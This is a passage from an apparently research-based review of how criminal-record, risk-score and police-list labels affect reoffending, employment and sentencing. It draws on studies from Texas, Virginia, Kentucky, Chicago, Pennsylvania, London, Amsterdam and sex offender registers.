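The evidence on hiding criminal records from employers is discouraging. Many American states and cities have "ban the box" rules, which stop employers from asking about criminal history on job applications. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel cite evaluations by Rose, who studied Seattle, and by Jackson and Zhao, who studied a Massachusetts reform of employers' access to criminal histories. Neither found that people with records benefited. Other researchers found that such rules reduced employment among groups with high conviction rates, apparently because employers who couldn't see individual records guessed from applicants'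 race instead. In the Texas data, employment did not noticeably change after Houston adopted a rule for city jobs in 2015, though the rule covered only one employer.

Mueller-Smith and Schnepel conclude that hiding a conviction is a poor substitute for never having one. A man convicted at 20 whose record is hidden at 30 has already lost ten years of work experience. A rule about application forms may also hide very little, because an employer may run a background check later in hiring. But the disappointing results are also consistent with the rival explanation of the Texas findings. If diversion worked mainly because of the threat that came with it, we would not expect hiding records to reproduce its benefits.

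### First offenders in Chicago

Jordan and colleagues studied 70,581 Chicago felony cases, filed between 1990 and 2007, that were randomly assigned to judges. More than 90 percent of the cases ended in some kind of conviction, so the results mainly concern the effect of prison on people who would have had a record anyway.

Among first offenders whose punishment depended on the judge, prison lowered the rate of new felony charges, and the rate was still lower seven years after sentencing. Their prison terms were mostly short, so time locked up can't explain such a lasting reduction, which the researchers attribute to deterrence. Among repeat offenders, prison reduced new charges only for about the first three years. When the researchers pooled the two groups, as most earlier studies had done, the effect after five years was not statistically significant.

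This finding counts against a simple version of labelling theory, in which a harsher official reaction always makes things worse. It doesn't contradict the Texas or Virginia results, because time in prison can deter people from crime even if a felony record harms them. The same person might avoid crime because he remembers prison and be unable to get hired because of his conviction.

The Chicago finding could mean that the Virginia estimate is too high. Humphries and colleagues argue that mixing up the effects of prison and conviction causes little long-run bias, largely because prison seems to have no effect after release. That argument is weaker if prison deters first offenders for years. Judge B probably convicts some first offenders without imprisoning them, and they would reoffend more without that deterrent. The comparison between judges would then count their extra offences as an effect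 of conviction, making the 23.5-point estimate too high. Humphries and colleagues found no difference in prison's effect between Virginians with and without a recent felony, but their estimates are imprecise. Their second method, which does not assume that prison affects everyone alike, still gave an estimate of 24 points.

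## People just above and just below a risk cut-off in courts and prisons

Researchers can best study the effect of a forecast, rather than of a criminal record, when an institution uses a fixed cut-off to turn scores into categories. If a defendant with 13 points is labelled "moderate risk" and one with 14 is labelled "high risk", the two are almost equally risky but carry different labels. Researchers can compare them using a regression discontinuity, as in the Texas study, but based on a score instead of a date.

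Most studies of risk scores measure what happened after a court or parole board began to use them. Legislatures need that information, but it can completely hide a label effect. Suppose a county jails 500 of every 1,000 defendants, then adopts a score that labels half of them high risk and half low risk. Judges respond by jailing 50 more of the high scorers and 50 fewer of the low scorers. If jail raises a person's chance of reoffending by 20 percentage points, ten more high scorers and ten fewer low scorers will reoffend. The county's total stays the same, so a before-and-after study would find no effect. To measure the label effect, researchers have to compare similar people in different categories.

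### Why a score is a harder cut-off than a date

Officials often place people on the opposite side of the cut-off from the one their score implies. In *Does Prison Harden Inmates?*, Chen and Shapiro (2006) studied federal prisoners scored on a scale from 0 to 36. The rules sent people with 6 points or fewer to minimum security and people with 7 to 9 points to low security. But only 48 percent of those who scored 6 were in minimum security, and 36 percent were in low security. Some exceptions were automatic, such as the rule that prisoners facing deportation could not go to minimum security whatever their score. Overrides shrink the difference in placement between the two sides, so researchers have to scale up their estimates, as in Texas, which also magnifies errors.

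Officials can also change the score. A prosecutor who wants a defendant to get probation might leave a point or two off the form. Researchers usually check for this by looking for too many people just below the line. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a Virginia sentencing score for which this check is weak. Many items on the form are worth a multiple of three points, so some totals are common and others rare whether or not anyone changes scores. They instead checked whether defendants' age, race, gender and criminal record changed abruptly at the line, and found no sign of this. However, about 30 percent of the defendants who seemed eligible had no score on file. The state's sentencing commission said that officials were more likely to skip the form when a prosecutor had already agreed to a fixed sentence.

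Other things may also change at the cut-off. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where the label changed from "moderate" to "high" risk between 13 and 14 points. After June 2011, defendants with 14 points also lost an official recommendation for release without money bail. The share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction also rose at that point, from about 40 percent to about 60 percent, presumably because a felony adds several points at once. A simple comparison of defendants with 13 and 14 points would therefore mix the effects of the label, the recommendation and the criminal record.

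Because scores are whole numbers, people on opposite sides of the line differ by at least one point. The results also apply only to people near the line. Virginia's line was meant to pick out the least risky quarter of certain nonviolent offenders, so a study of it measures the effect on people who nearly qualified for leniency, not the effect of a high score on someone at the top of the scale.

### Security levels in federal and Californian prisons

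Chen and Shapiro used records on 948 people who left federal prisons in the first half of 1987. Staff had calculated each person's score from seven items, such as the severity of the offence, earlier escapes and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily. The scoring rules did not allow staff to use personal judgement. The table shows the people near the first cut-off.

| Score | People | In minimum security | Rearrested within two years |
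|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47 | 57% | 45% |
| 6 | 44 | 48% | 41% |
| 7 | 31 | 3% | 55% |
| 8 | 20 | 10% | 55% |
| 9 | 33 | 9% | 36% |

Of the 44 people who scored 6 points, 18 were rearrested, compared with 17 of the 31 who scored 7. A difference of 14 percentage points between groups this small could easily be chance. To use the whole sample, Chen and Shapiro fitted a smooth curve through the rearrest rates at every score and allowed it to jump at each cut-off. They estimated a jump of 25 percentage points at two years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 47. The estimates at one and three years were 18 and 20 percentage points, and both fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

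The result depends partly on the curve fitted to the data. Of the 948 people, 411 scored zero, and only 10 percent of them had a new arrest within two years, compared with 28 percent of those who scored 1. A curve that climbs so steeply at the bottom may fit badly further up, although Chen and Shapiro got similar results with slightly simpler and more complicated curves. The people just above the line may also have differed from those just below it. By the same method, they were 20 percentage points less likely to be married and 19 points less likely to have had a job before their arrest, though neither gap was clearly distinguishable from chance. Controlling for such differences cut the two-year estimate from 25 points to 20, and the confidence interval then included zero.

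If the effect is real, conditions in prison are a more likely cause than the score. In a national survey of federal prisoners, 14 percent of those in minimum security had been allowed out on furlough, compared with 2.5 percent in low security. Prisoners in low security were about three times as likely to have assaulted another inmate. Chen and Shapiro also looked at 211 people who had scores but were in prison medical facilities, where the score did not determine their living conditions. Their rearrests showed no jump at the cut-off. If the score harmed people because it stayed on their record after release, it should have harmed this group too. But only 17 of them scored 6 and 19 scored 7, so the test could have missed a large effect.

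Closer monitoring after release could also explain the effect, though Chen and Shapiro knew of no federal parole policy that tied supervision to a person's former security level, and the effect remained when they excluded parole violations.

A California experiment avoided the problem of fitting a curve by assigning men to prisons at random. All had been classified at security level III, the second highest of four, and the state sent some to level III prisons and others to level I prisons. Gerald Gaes and Scott Camp reported in 2009 that the men sent to level III prisons later returned to prison at a rate 31 percent higher than the others. Some may have returned for breaching parole rules, but with random assignment the two groups should have breached those rules equally often unless the prisons changed them. The experiment makes the federal result more believable.

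Both studies are evidence against the idea that harsher conditions deter people from returning to prison. They support placing fewer people in high security only if the conditions there cause the harm. Chen and Shapiro point out that the other prisoners may cause it instead. In that case, a person moved from low to minimum security would benefit from calmer neighbours, but those neighbours might do worse because of him. Total offending would stay roughly the same. The classification would still have harmed the people just above the cut-off, but abolishing it would mostly move that harm to others.

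### Virginia's box for low-risk offenders

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud felonies for whom its guidelines would otherwise recommend jail or prison. If the score was low enough, an official ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. Otherwise, the box was left empty. Judges could find the exact score further back in the paperwork.

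Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and got sentences about 23 percent longer. Judges made the final decision. They diverted only 44 percent of the defendants recommended for diversion from jail or prison, and 16 percent of those without that recommendation.

People just above the cut-off were 8 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing, and 6 points less likely within seven years. If being treated as too risky for leniency had pushed them into crime, they should have been more likely to face one. Stevenson and Doleac found no significant difference in new felony convictions. The estimates for charges also look too large. Sentences averaged about 11 months, so a 23 percent increase in sentence length is roughly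 ten weeks. Their calculations imply that doubling a sentence would cut the chance of a new felony charge within three years by 35 points, when only about 33 to 40 percent of Virginia's nonviolent offenders faced such a charge at all. A modest reduction from keeping people locked up, exaggerated by chance, would fit these results.

The Virginia and federal prison findings are less contradictory than they look. In the federal study, everyone was in prison, and the cut-off affected where and with whom they served their time. In Virginia, it affected whether and for how long people were locked up. Jordan and colleagues' finding that prison reduced new charges among first offenders in Chicago is also compatible with the Virginia result. In each case, the effect depends on the consequences officials attached to the category.

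Officials also came to rely less on the Virginia score. The gap in sentences between defendants just above and just below the cut-off was widest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of low-risk defendants that judges diverted fell gradually from 45–50 percent to 35–40 percent. One judge, speaking to other researchers, compared using the tool to going to a psychic.

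### A level and a recommendation in Kentucky

Kentucky's bail score makes it possible to separate the effect of a risk label from the effect of an official recommendation based on it. Court officers scored each arrested person from 0 to 24 and told a judge by phone whether the person's risk was low, moderate or high, but not the score itself. A law that took effect in June 2011 added a recommendation to release people at the low and moderate levels without requiring money, while the scoring stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

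Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. The table shows how many more defendants got bail without a money condition just below each cut-off than just above it.

| Line and period | What changes at the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate/high, before the law | Level; prior felonies | 6.5 points |
| Moderate/high, after the law | Level; prior felonies; recommendation | 12.7 points |
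| Low/moderate, after the law | Level, with the same recommendation on both sides | 9.9 points |

Subtracting the first row from the second removes the effects of the level and of the extra felony convictions, which are present in both rows. The remaining 6.2 points are the effect of the recommendation. This is an increase of about 40 percent, because 16 percent of defendants who scored 14 got bail without money. Albright puts the increase at 30 to 40 percent after allowing for judges who ignored the risk levels before the law required them to be considered.

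The third row comes closest to showing how a label affects an official's decision. Defendants with nearly the same forecast got the same recommendation, but judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to release those labelled "low" without money bail than those labelled "moderate". Judges heard the label but not the score, so a one-point difference in score sounded much bigger than it was.

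Albright did not track what the defendants did next. Some people stay in jail because they can't pay money bail, and Albright cites work by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang showing that detention before trial makes conviction more likely. The Virginia evidence on felony convictions suggests that a conviction may in turn lead to more offending. A "moderate" label could therefore increase offending through money bail, detention and conviction, but nobody has measured this whole sequence for people on either side of the cut-off.

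Judges may follow recommendations partly because they can then share the blame with the people who wrote them if a released defendant commits a serious crime. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. Virginia's separate risk score for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentence, but after its introduction people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up and got sentences about 24 percent shorter. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they felt safer being lenient when a low score backed them up, which may explain the change.

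### When some officials never see the score

The cleanest way to test whether a score affects decisions is to calculate it for everyone and randomize whether the official sees it. Kosuke Imai and colleagues did this with a pretrial score in Dane County, Wisconsin, and found that showing the judge the score made little difference overall to the judge's decisions or to how defendants behaved before trial. This is a reason not to assume that every score matters. However, the result comes from a single county, and a judge who already knows a defendant's charges and record may learn little from a score based on much the same facts.

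Pennsylvania's parole board produced a similar test by accident. Richard Berk, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, helped to develop forecasts of whether each prisoner would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for another crime or not arrested at all. While the system was starting up in the second half of 2012, some forecasts arrived too late for the hearing. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) compared these cases with those in which the board had the forecast in time. The two groups were alike on most characteristics, but the group with timely forecasts had a larger share of prisoners whose current offence was violent, so Berk analysed those prisoners separately.

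Among prisoners whose current offence was not violent, the board paroled 39 percent of those with a highly reliable forecast of violent crime, compared with 54 percent when the same kind of forecast arrived too late for the board to use. Among prisoners whose current offence was violent, it paroled 41 percent when the forecast arrived in time and 40 percent when it did not. The forecast may therefore have influenced decisions only when the board did not already have an obvious reason to worry. But this is one gap among many, so it would be unwise to rely on it, and Berk concluded that the overall pattern of releases had not changed.

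### What happened when courts and parole boards adopted a score

After Virginia introduced risk scores, sentences fell for people with low scores and rose for people with high ones, leaving the total about the same. Supporters of scores hope that such a shift will reduce crime without using more cells, but reoffending did not fall. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones, before and after the change. In 2019 they reported a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. Stevenson and Doleac (2023, *Online Appendix*) put the rise at 0.8 points, which is not statistically significant.

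The score's limited accuracy may be part of the reason. If we pick one person who reoffended and one who did not, the first has the higher Virginia score about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A more complicated model that Stevenson and Doleac built from a wider set of facts reached only 59 percent. Judges also had aims other than preventing crime. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the 9 points for having been locked up five or more times as an adult, but judges often go easier on young people because they consider them less to blame. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older ones with the same score and recommended sentence. The score still raised their chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation in which judges followed the score fully, the rise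 was 15 percentage points.

Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, began using a research-based pretrial risk score on 14 January 2013. It had used none before, and afterwards it scored more than three-quarters of the people it booked into jail. According to Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent and release without money bail rose by 6.5 percent. Neither change lasted beyond two months. Violent crime before trial did not increase, and the paper found weaker evidence of a rise in nonviolent crime.

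This study also uses a regression discontinuity, but its cut-off is the date the policy began, according to an earlier version by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018). The people booked after that date include low, moderate and high scorers, so the study measures the effect of adopting a score and can't show the effect of being placed in the high group.

Berk's main result for Pennsylvania is the most favourable to scores, and it also concerns the effect of adopting them. He compared 10,381 prisoners paroled after their first hearing, some before the parole board had forecasts for most cases and some after. The odds of being arrested while on parole, relative to no arrest, fell by 19 percent for nonviolent crimes and 34 percent for violent crimes. By a rough conversion, the share of parolees with any arrest fell from about 35 percent to about 30 percent.

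The forecasts may not have caused all of this. They came in gradually over six months, so there was no single date on which the board's information changed. Berk tried four dates and got much the same answer each time, so the result doesn't depend on which one he chose, but the data also don't show a break at any particular moment. He assumed that arrests would otherwise have followed a straight-line trend. When he allowed for curved trends, the estimates stayed similar but became much less precise. Staff had also spent months explaining to board members how to judge risk, and Berk thinks this may have changed their decisions as much as the forecasts did. Although the overall pattern of releases held steady, his projections suggest that the board would decide a substantial number of individual cases differently once it had forecasts. But these changes seem mostly to involve prisoners likely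 to be arrested for a nonviolent crime or not at all, because the board's usual information already indicated much the same risks of violence. It is therefore hard to see how the forecasts alone could have cut the odds of a violent arrest by a third.

In a review, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 studies covering 1.44 million people and found that adopting risk assessment tools was associated with small falls in both restrictive placements and reoffending. Neither fall was statistically significant after they removed the studies with the weakest designs, so a court that adopts a score shouldn't count on either benefit. The review doesn't settle whether scores harm the people placed in the high group, because small harms to them and small benefits to low scorers could produce the same averages.

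### When officers overrule the category

Every override makes the category a less reliable guide to what happened to a person. Officials who override a score may also know something that it leaves out. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, examined this possibility among people on parole in Georgia. A score from 1 to 10 recommended standard supervision for people at 5 or below, high supervision from 6 to 8, and specialized supervision at 9 and 10. The study covered the 8,352 people whose scores were next to one of these cut-offs. Officers overruled the recommendation for about a quarter of them.

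When officers chose stricter supervision than the score recommended, people were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years than when officers followed the score. People moved to lighter supervision showed no significant difference. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers can spot who needs closer supervision. Closer supervision ought to uncover more offences, so detection can't explain the lower arrest rate.

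Selection could easily explain this, however. The people moved up were older on average, had fewer earlier drug and property arrests, and were less likely to have been in prison for a property offence, all of which tend to go with fewer new arrests. They also had more violence in their records, which may be what worried the officers. As the researchers added controls, the estimated benefit shrank from about 7 points to about 5, and officers' unrecorded impressions may account for some of the rest. In the randomised trial in Philadelphia, which is better evidence on this point, intensive supervision of high-risk probationers did not reduce new offences.

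The Georgia records may allow a stronger test. Assamidanov and Powell say parolees were assigned to officers at random. If so, researchers could compare the parolees of officers who often move people up with those of officers who rarely do, as others have compared strict and lenient judges. The published analysis instead compares parolees who got an override with those who did not, and officers chose who got one.

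## Police lists and public registers of people judged dangerous

Police forces keep lists of people they think are dangerous. Courts and parole boards score people who already have a case in front of them, but the police can list someone who faces no charge. If only the police see the list, most of its harm should come from closer watching. Officers may stop a listed person more often, suspect him sooner or push for a heavier charge. A public register also reaches employers, landlords and neighbours, who can turn him away, so most of its harm should come from exclusion.

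### Chicago's list of 426 people

The Strategic Subjects List, which brought police to Robert McDaniel's door, is also the best-studied list. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated its first year. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had built a score for the Chicago Police Department that estimated how likely each person with an arrest record was to die in a homicide. The score used only two kinds of link. A first-degree link meant that police had arrested the person together with someone who later died in a homicide. A second-degree link meant that police had arrested the person with someone who was still alive but had been arrested with a later homicide victim. The score counted links over five years, gave recent ones more weight and assumed that each extra link raised the risk by more than the one before. It ignored what the person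 had done and didn't distinguish likely victims from likely gunmen.

The department planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each of its 22 districts, plus everyone with the maximum score. Its operations centre then used its own intelligence to change the selection. The final list, dated 26 March 2013, had 426 names.

District commanders had to act on the list, but nobody told them how. The researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district and watched 48 presentations at the meetings where senior officers questioned commanders about crime. More than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. Seven districts sent officers to find the people on it, ten told officers to make contact if they happened to notice them, and five did some of each. Only one district offered anything like a formal programme, in which the commander and a charity worker visited people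 to warn them of their risk, and it reached less than 5 percent of those listed. At some meetings, senior officers urged commanders to stop arresting listed people for minor offences and instead look for ways to detain them for longer.

So being listed brought little treatment beyond police attention, which makes Chicago a fairly good test of a list that police mostly kept to themselves. The department refused to assign people to the list at random. But some high scorers had been left off, and districts with few high scorers had listed people with lower scores, so Saunders and colleagues could compare listed people with unlisted ones. They took 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim and weighted them to resemble the people on the list, much as the panel studies weighted diverted and processed youths.

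| | Listed | Comparison group, weighted | Comparison group, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 426 | equivalent to 273 | 17,754 |
| Average age at last arrest | 22.6 | 22.9 | 26.2 |
| Average earlier arrests | 18.9 | 18.1 | 11.3 |
| Average risk score | 269 | 209 | 30 |

The next table compares the two groups over the following year, after a further adjustment for the remaining differences in scores and second-degree links.

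| Outcome within a year | Odds for listed people, relative to the comparison group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Officer filled in a contact card | 1.48 | Yes |
| Any recorded dealing with the police | 1.39 | Yes |
| Any arrest | 1.22 | No |
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 | No |
| Arrest for homicide | 1.57 | No |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |

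The list did not measurably protect anyone, but the estimates for victims are very imprecise. By a rough calculation, the odds of being shot could have fallen by about 60 percent or risen by about 75 percent. The list also missed nearly all of the people it was meant to find, since only three of the victims in Chicago's 405 homicides that year were on it. More than 99 percent of the listed people survived the year. Homicides across the city fell after the list came out, but the decline was already under way. The researchers found similar falls when they tested each of the six months before as a false start date.

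### Why police arrested more of them for shootings

The figure of 2.88 is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the weighted comparison group. By another rough calculation, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.7.

Labelling theory suggests that being listed led people to take part in more shootings. Saunders and colleagues doubt it. Shooters and shooting victims are often the same people, so more of the listed people should also have been shot. The officers they interviewed spoke openly about the pilot's faults but never mentioned a surge in shootings. The data included the shooting date for only five of the nine arrests, and one of those five shootings happened before the list existed. This evidence makes a large increase in shootings unlikely, but it can't rule out two or three extra ones, which would be enough to change the result.

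The police department explained the extra arrests by saying that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. This would be a detection effect. It fits the finding that extra contact between police and listed people explained almost none of the extra arrests, since a detective can pick a name from a list without having met the person. Saunders and colleagues lean towards this reading and suggest that the list may have helped police identify more perpetrators. But they counted arrests, and a detective who starts from a list of likely suspects can also arrest the wrong person.

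Selection is at least as plausible an explanation. The weighted comparison group still had lower scores than the listed people, and no adjustment can allow for the private intelligence that the operations centre used. Its staff may have known, for example, that one man was feuding with a rival group and that another with the same score had moved away. If they used such knowledge to decide whom to list, listed people would have had more shooting arrests even if police had never acted on the list. That would also explain why police contact played so small a part. In groups of equal size, nine arrests against five would be a ratio of only 1.8, so much of the 2.88 presumably comes from the statistical adjustment, and 14 arrests are a weak basis for an adjustment that large.

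The researchers also tested five outcomes related to gun violence. Even if the list affected none of them, there would be up to a 7 percent chance of at least one result as strong as this one. Police use of the list for leads, together with remaining differences between the people listed and the comparison group, could easily explain the arrests. The evidence that the list made anyone more violent is very weak.

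### From a pilot to nearly 400,000 scores

The Chicago Police Department was using the fifth version of its risk model by the time the evaluation of the first came out, and nobody evaluated versions two to five. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), 399,412 people had a score by July 2018, because the department scored everyone with an arrest in the previous four years. A gunshot victim who had never been arrested got no score.

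The later versions of the list counted a person's own arrests for violence and illegal gun possession, whether or not a court convicted him. So if an officer used the list to choose a suspect, the arrest could raise that person's next score. The department also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who stayed out of trouble during those years kept his old score.

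Officers who used the scores often misunderstood them. The department had confirmed only 16 percent of the people with a score as gang members, but one district commander put the share of members and associates at about 95 percent, and an intelligence officer thought everyone with a score was in a gang. A score reflected little more than a past arrest and the person's age. Any label shared without an explanation can be misread in this way.

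Chicago's inspector general also described several ways a score could lead to secondary sanctioning. From March 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports, which outside agencies could read and the department sometimes sent to prosecutors. Commanders could use a high score as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. Under a departmental order, people who had received a warning visit could face harsher charges at their next arrest, even if no court had ever convicted them. The inspector general did not count how often any of this happened, so the findings do not show how much harm resulted.

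The police ended the scoring programme on 1 November 2019. The warning visits continued, and people whom officers referred in other ways could still face the harsher charges.

### What audits of other lists measured

Audits of other police lists have mostly documented mistakes and intrusion. In Los Angeles, police gave people points for gang membership, for being on probation or parole, for arrests involving violence or guns, and for each "quality police contact" in the past two years. Analysts in each area were meant to list the 12 highest scorers as "Chronic Offenders". The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found 637 people in the database, 112 of whom had no points. Some areas had taken names from detectives or patrol officers instead. Among people whose points were broken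 down in the database, 44 percent had no more than one arrest for violence.

Most people on the list seem to have noticed little. Almost 30 percent had no activity on file, and when officers tried to make contact or check on someone's parole or probation, they failed to find the person about 70 percent of the time. For about half of the entries, which included many arrests and stops, the auditors could not tell whether the programme had prompted them, so they could not assess its overall impact. The department's research partner had credited the wider operation with a fall in homicides from 36 to 16 in the pilot area between 2011 and 2012. But that operation also sent extra patrols to high-crime streets, and a figure for the whole area doesn't measure what happened to the people on the list. In April 2019, the police chief told the city's police commission that he planned to scrap the list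 (Police Magazine, 2019).

Wilson reports that evidence from the lawsuit over the Pasco County list included an email in which a deputy wrote that the aim was to make people leave the area or end up in prison. Another deputy said his most significant achievement of the year was helping to get people, most of them prolific offenders, evicted from 13 addresses, and his supervisor praised him. So a police list can also lead to people losing their homes, even if no landlord ever reads it.

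The legal outcome was less clear than the plaintiffs' lawyers suggested. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) records that deputies' visits went beyond what the law allows an ordinary visitor and interfered with family life. It provides for a payment of $105,000 to the four plaintiffs and records that the sheriff denied liability. The judge had already found that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, and the case ended before a trial could decide whether deputies had violated the Constitution in carrying them out. Neither the court nor the parties measured whether the list made the people on it offend more or less.

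London's Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots to identify and score people it believed were in gangs, and graded them red, amber or green by the harm they might do. The *Gangs Matrix Review* (2018), by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), analysed more than 7,000 people who had been on the Matrix. It concluded that the Matrix reduced both offending and victimisation among them, and that the reductions lasted after people came off it. The reviewers could not identify the reason because the data from partner agencies were too limited.

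A fall in offending after listing does not necessarily contradict labelling theory, because police tend to list people when their offending is at its worst. Suppose that 1,000 young men each have a 30 percent chance of committing a violent offence in any year, and police list the 300 who do so this year. Only about 90 of them will do so next year, a fall of 70 percent that the list did not cause. The men on the Matrix were also in their early twenties, an age at which many people start to offend less, and about a third of them were in custody in 2018. The Mayor of London's public summary, *Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review* (2018), does not give the size of the reductions or mention a comparison with similar people whom the police never listed. Without such a comparison, the falls are weak evidence that the Matrix helped, though they make it harder to argue that it seriously harmed the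 average person on it.

The same review found that 38 percent of people on the Matrix at any one time had a harm score of zero, and that 80 percent were Black, more than the reviewers could explain by rates of gang violence. After the review, the police re-examined 1,338 people in the green band and removed 488 of them, according to MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2021). Researchers could have compared what later happened to the people removed and the people kept on, although the groups would have differed from the start if, as seems likely, officers removed the people who worried them least. The annual reviews instead tracked the size and make-up of the list. By December 2021 it had 1,933 names, about half its peak, and 65 percent were still in the green band, according to MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix*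 (2022).

The Matrix also shows how easily a secret list can spread. Police shared it with local councils and other agencies. In 2017 an employee of Newham council emailed an unredacted copy to 44 people, and photographs of it later reached gang members. Some people on the leaked list became victims of violence that year, but the data protection regulator could not say whether the leak was to blame. The regulator fined the council in a case that Professional Security describes as part of a wider inquiry into the Matrix. OnLondon's *Met police slammed for multiple and serious failures* reports that in 2018 the regulator also found that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from perpetrators, or high-risk people from low-risk ones. A boy listed because a gang had attacked him could therefore look like a gang member to anyone who received the file.

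The police removed more than 1,100 people from the Gangs Matrix in 2022 while facing a court challenge, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*. The Metropolitan Police say they stopped using the Matrix on 13 February 2024 and replaced it with a Violence Harm Assessment. Ffrench and Whitfield, who write from the side of the people who challenged the Matrix, say the new tool scores people on particular offences, lists them for a limited time and does not pass their details to other agencies. Those changes should reduce the ways that being listed can lead to exclusion. Ffrench and Whitfield also say that 67 percent of the people listed are Black and that the police have not explained why.

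The Dutch lists attach more help to the label. Amsterdam's Top600 covers people with repeated arrests for crimes such as robbery and burglary, and its Top400 covers younger people who the city fears will go the same way. Each person gets a coordinator who brings together the police, schools and care services. City monitoring has reported less reoffending among people on the Top600. But Amsterdam also picks people when their records are at their worst, so the fall is as hard to interpret as London's. Nirit Peled's documentary *Moeders* (2022) tells the stories of mothers whose sons were on the Top400 and who found the help hard to separate from the surveillance. Their accounts are evidence of intrusion into family life, but they can't show whether the boys offended more than they would have otherwise.

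### Registers that the public can search

American sex offender laws let researchers compare a label that only the police see with one that anyone can see. Registration requires people convicted of a sexual offence to give the police their address and keep it up to date. Community notification makes this information public, now mostly on searchable websites. States introduced the two at different times, mainly in the 1990s, so researchers can estimate their effects separately.

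J. J. Prescott and Jonah Rockoff estimated the effect of registration in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?* (2011), using records of crimes reported to the police in 15 states. They reasoned that registration can help the police only if there are people on the register, so its effect should grow with the register's size. They found that a register of average size reduced reported sex offences by about 13 percent, mainly through a fall in offences against people the offender knew, such as relatives, friends and neighbours. This is what one would expect if registered people offended less because the police knew where to find them.

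Notification may deter people who are not on the register, because they fear being added to it. But it may make people already on it more likely to reoffend, because the threat of exposure no longer deters them and they may have lost the job or home that gave them a reason to stay out of trouble. Prescott and Rockoff found that notification reduced offences overall where registers were small, but that the benefit shrank as registers grew. They concluded that notification probably deters first offences and may increase reoffending by people already registered.

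They inferred this from state totals, without following any registered person, so the evidence is less direct than a study of individuals. They counted reported crimes rather than arrests, which removes most of the detection problem. But a family may be less willing to report a father if a conviction would put his name and address on a website, and notification would then seem to prevent crimes that had only gone unreported.

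Other studies support the idea that notification does harm through exclusion. Jill Levenson and Leo Cotter surveyed 183 registered men in Florida in 2005, and about a third said they had lost a job or a home, or had suffered threats, harassment or damage to property. The men may have blamed the register for some losses that came from the conviction itself. House prices, which do not depend on anyone's memory, also support this idea. In a North Carolina county, Leigh Linden and Rockoff found in 2008 that homes within a tenth of a mile of a registered offender lost about 4 percent of their value after he moved in.

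If registration prevents some crime and notification causes some, studies that measure their combined effect should find little change. Kristen Zgoba and Meghan Mitchell pooled 18 studies of almost 475,000 people in a 2021 meta-analysis and found no significant effect of registration and notification on reoffending, sexual or otherwise. This is evidence against the claim that registers greatly increase reoffending on average, but also evidence that the laws fail at their main purpose, which was to stop known offenders from reoffending. It doesn't contradict Prescott and Rockoff, whose evidence for deterrence concerns people not yet on a register, because studies of reoffending don't include them.

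An average near zero could also hide differences between people. Minnesota sorts registered offenders into three risk levels and warns whole communities only about people in the top level. Grant Duwe and William Donnay found in 2008 that people in this level committed fewer new sexual offences than similar people released before the law took effect. The top level also brought close supervision, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a public label harms everyone, particularly when a state applies it only to a few high-risk people.

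Children have the most to lose from being publicly labelled dangerous, and they pose the least risk. South Carolina puts some children who commit sexual offences on a register for life. Elizabeth Letourneau and Kevin Armstrong matched 111 registered boys there with 111 unregistered boys by age, race, earlier record and type of offence. Over about four years, only two of the 222 were convicted of a new sexual offence, too few to compare the groups. The registered boys had more convictions for offences that were neither sexual nor violent, but this may be because they behaved worse or because officials watched them more closely. A larger study that Letourneau and colleagues published in 2009 followed 1,275 boys for an average of nine years and found that registration did not reduce sexual reoffending.

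To study harm to the boys themselves, Letourneau and colleagues later surveyed 251 boys aged 12 to 17 who were in treatment for harmful sexual behaviour, 73 of whom had been on a register. In the results, published in 2018, registered boys were about four times as likely as the others to have attempted suicide in the past month, and about five times as likely to say that an adult had approached them for sex in the past year. The researchers surveyed the boys only once, so some of these problems may have begun before registration, and judges may have registered the boys with the most difficult lives. Still, a public register could help an adult find a vulnerable child to approach.

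## Risk flags in schools, credit, job programmes and child protection

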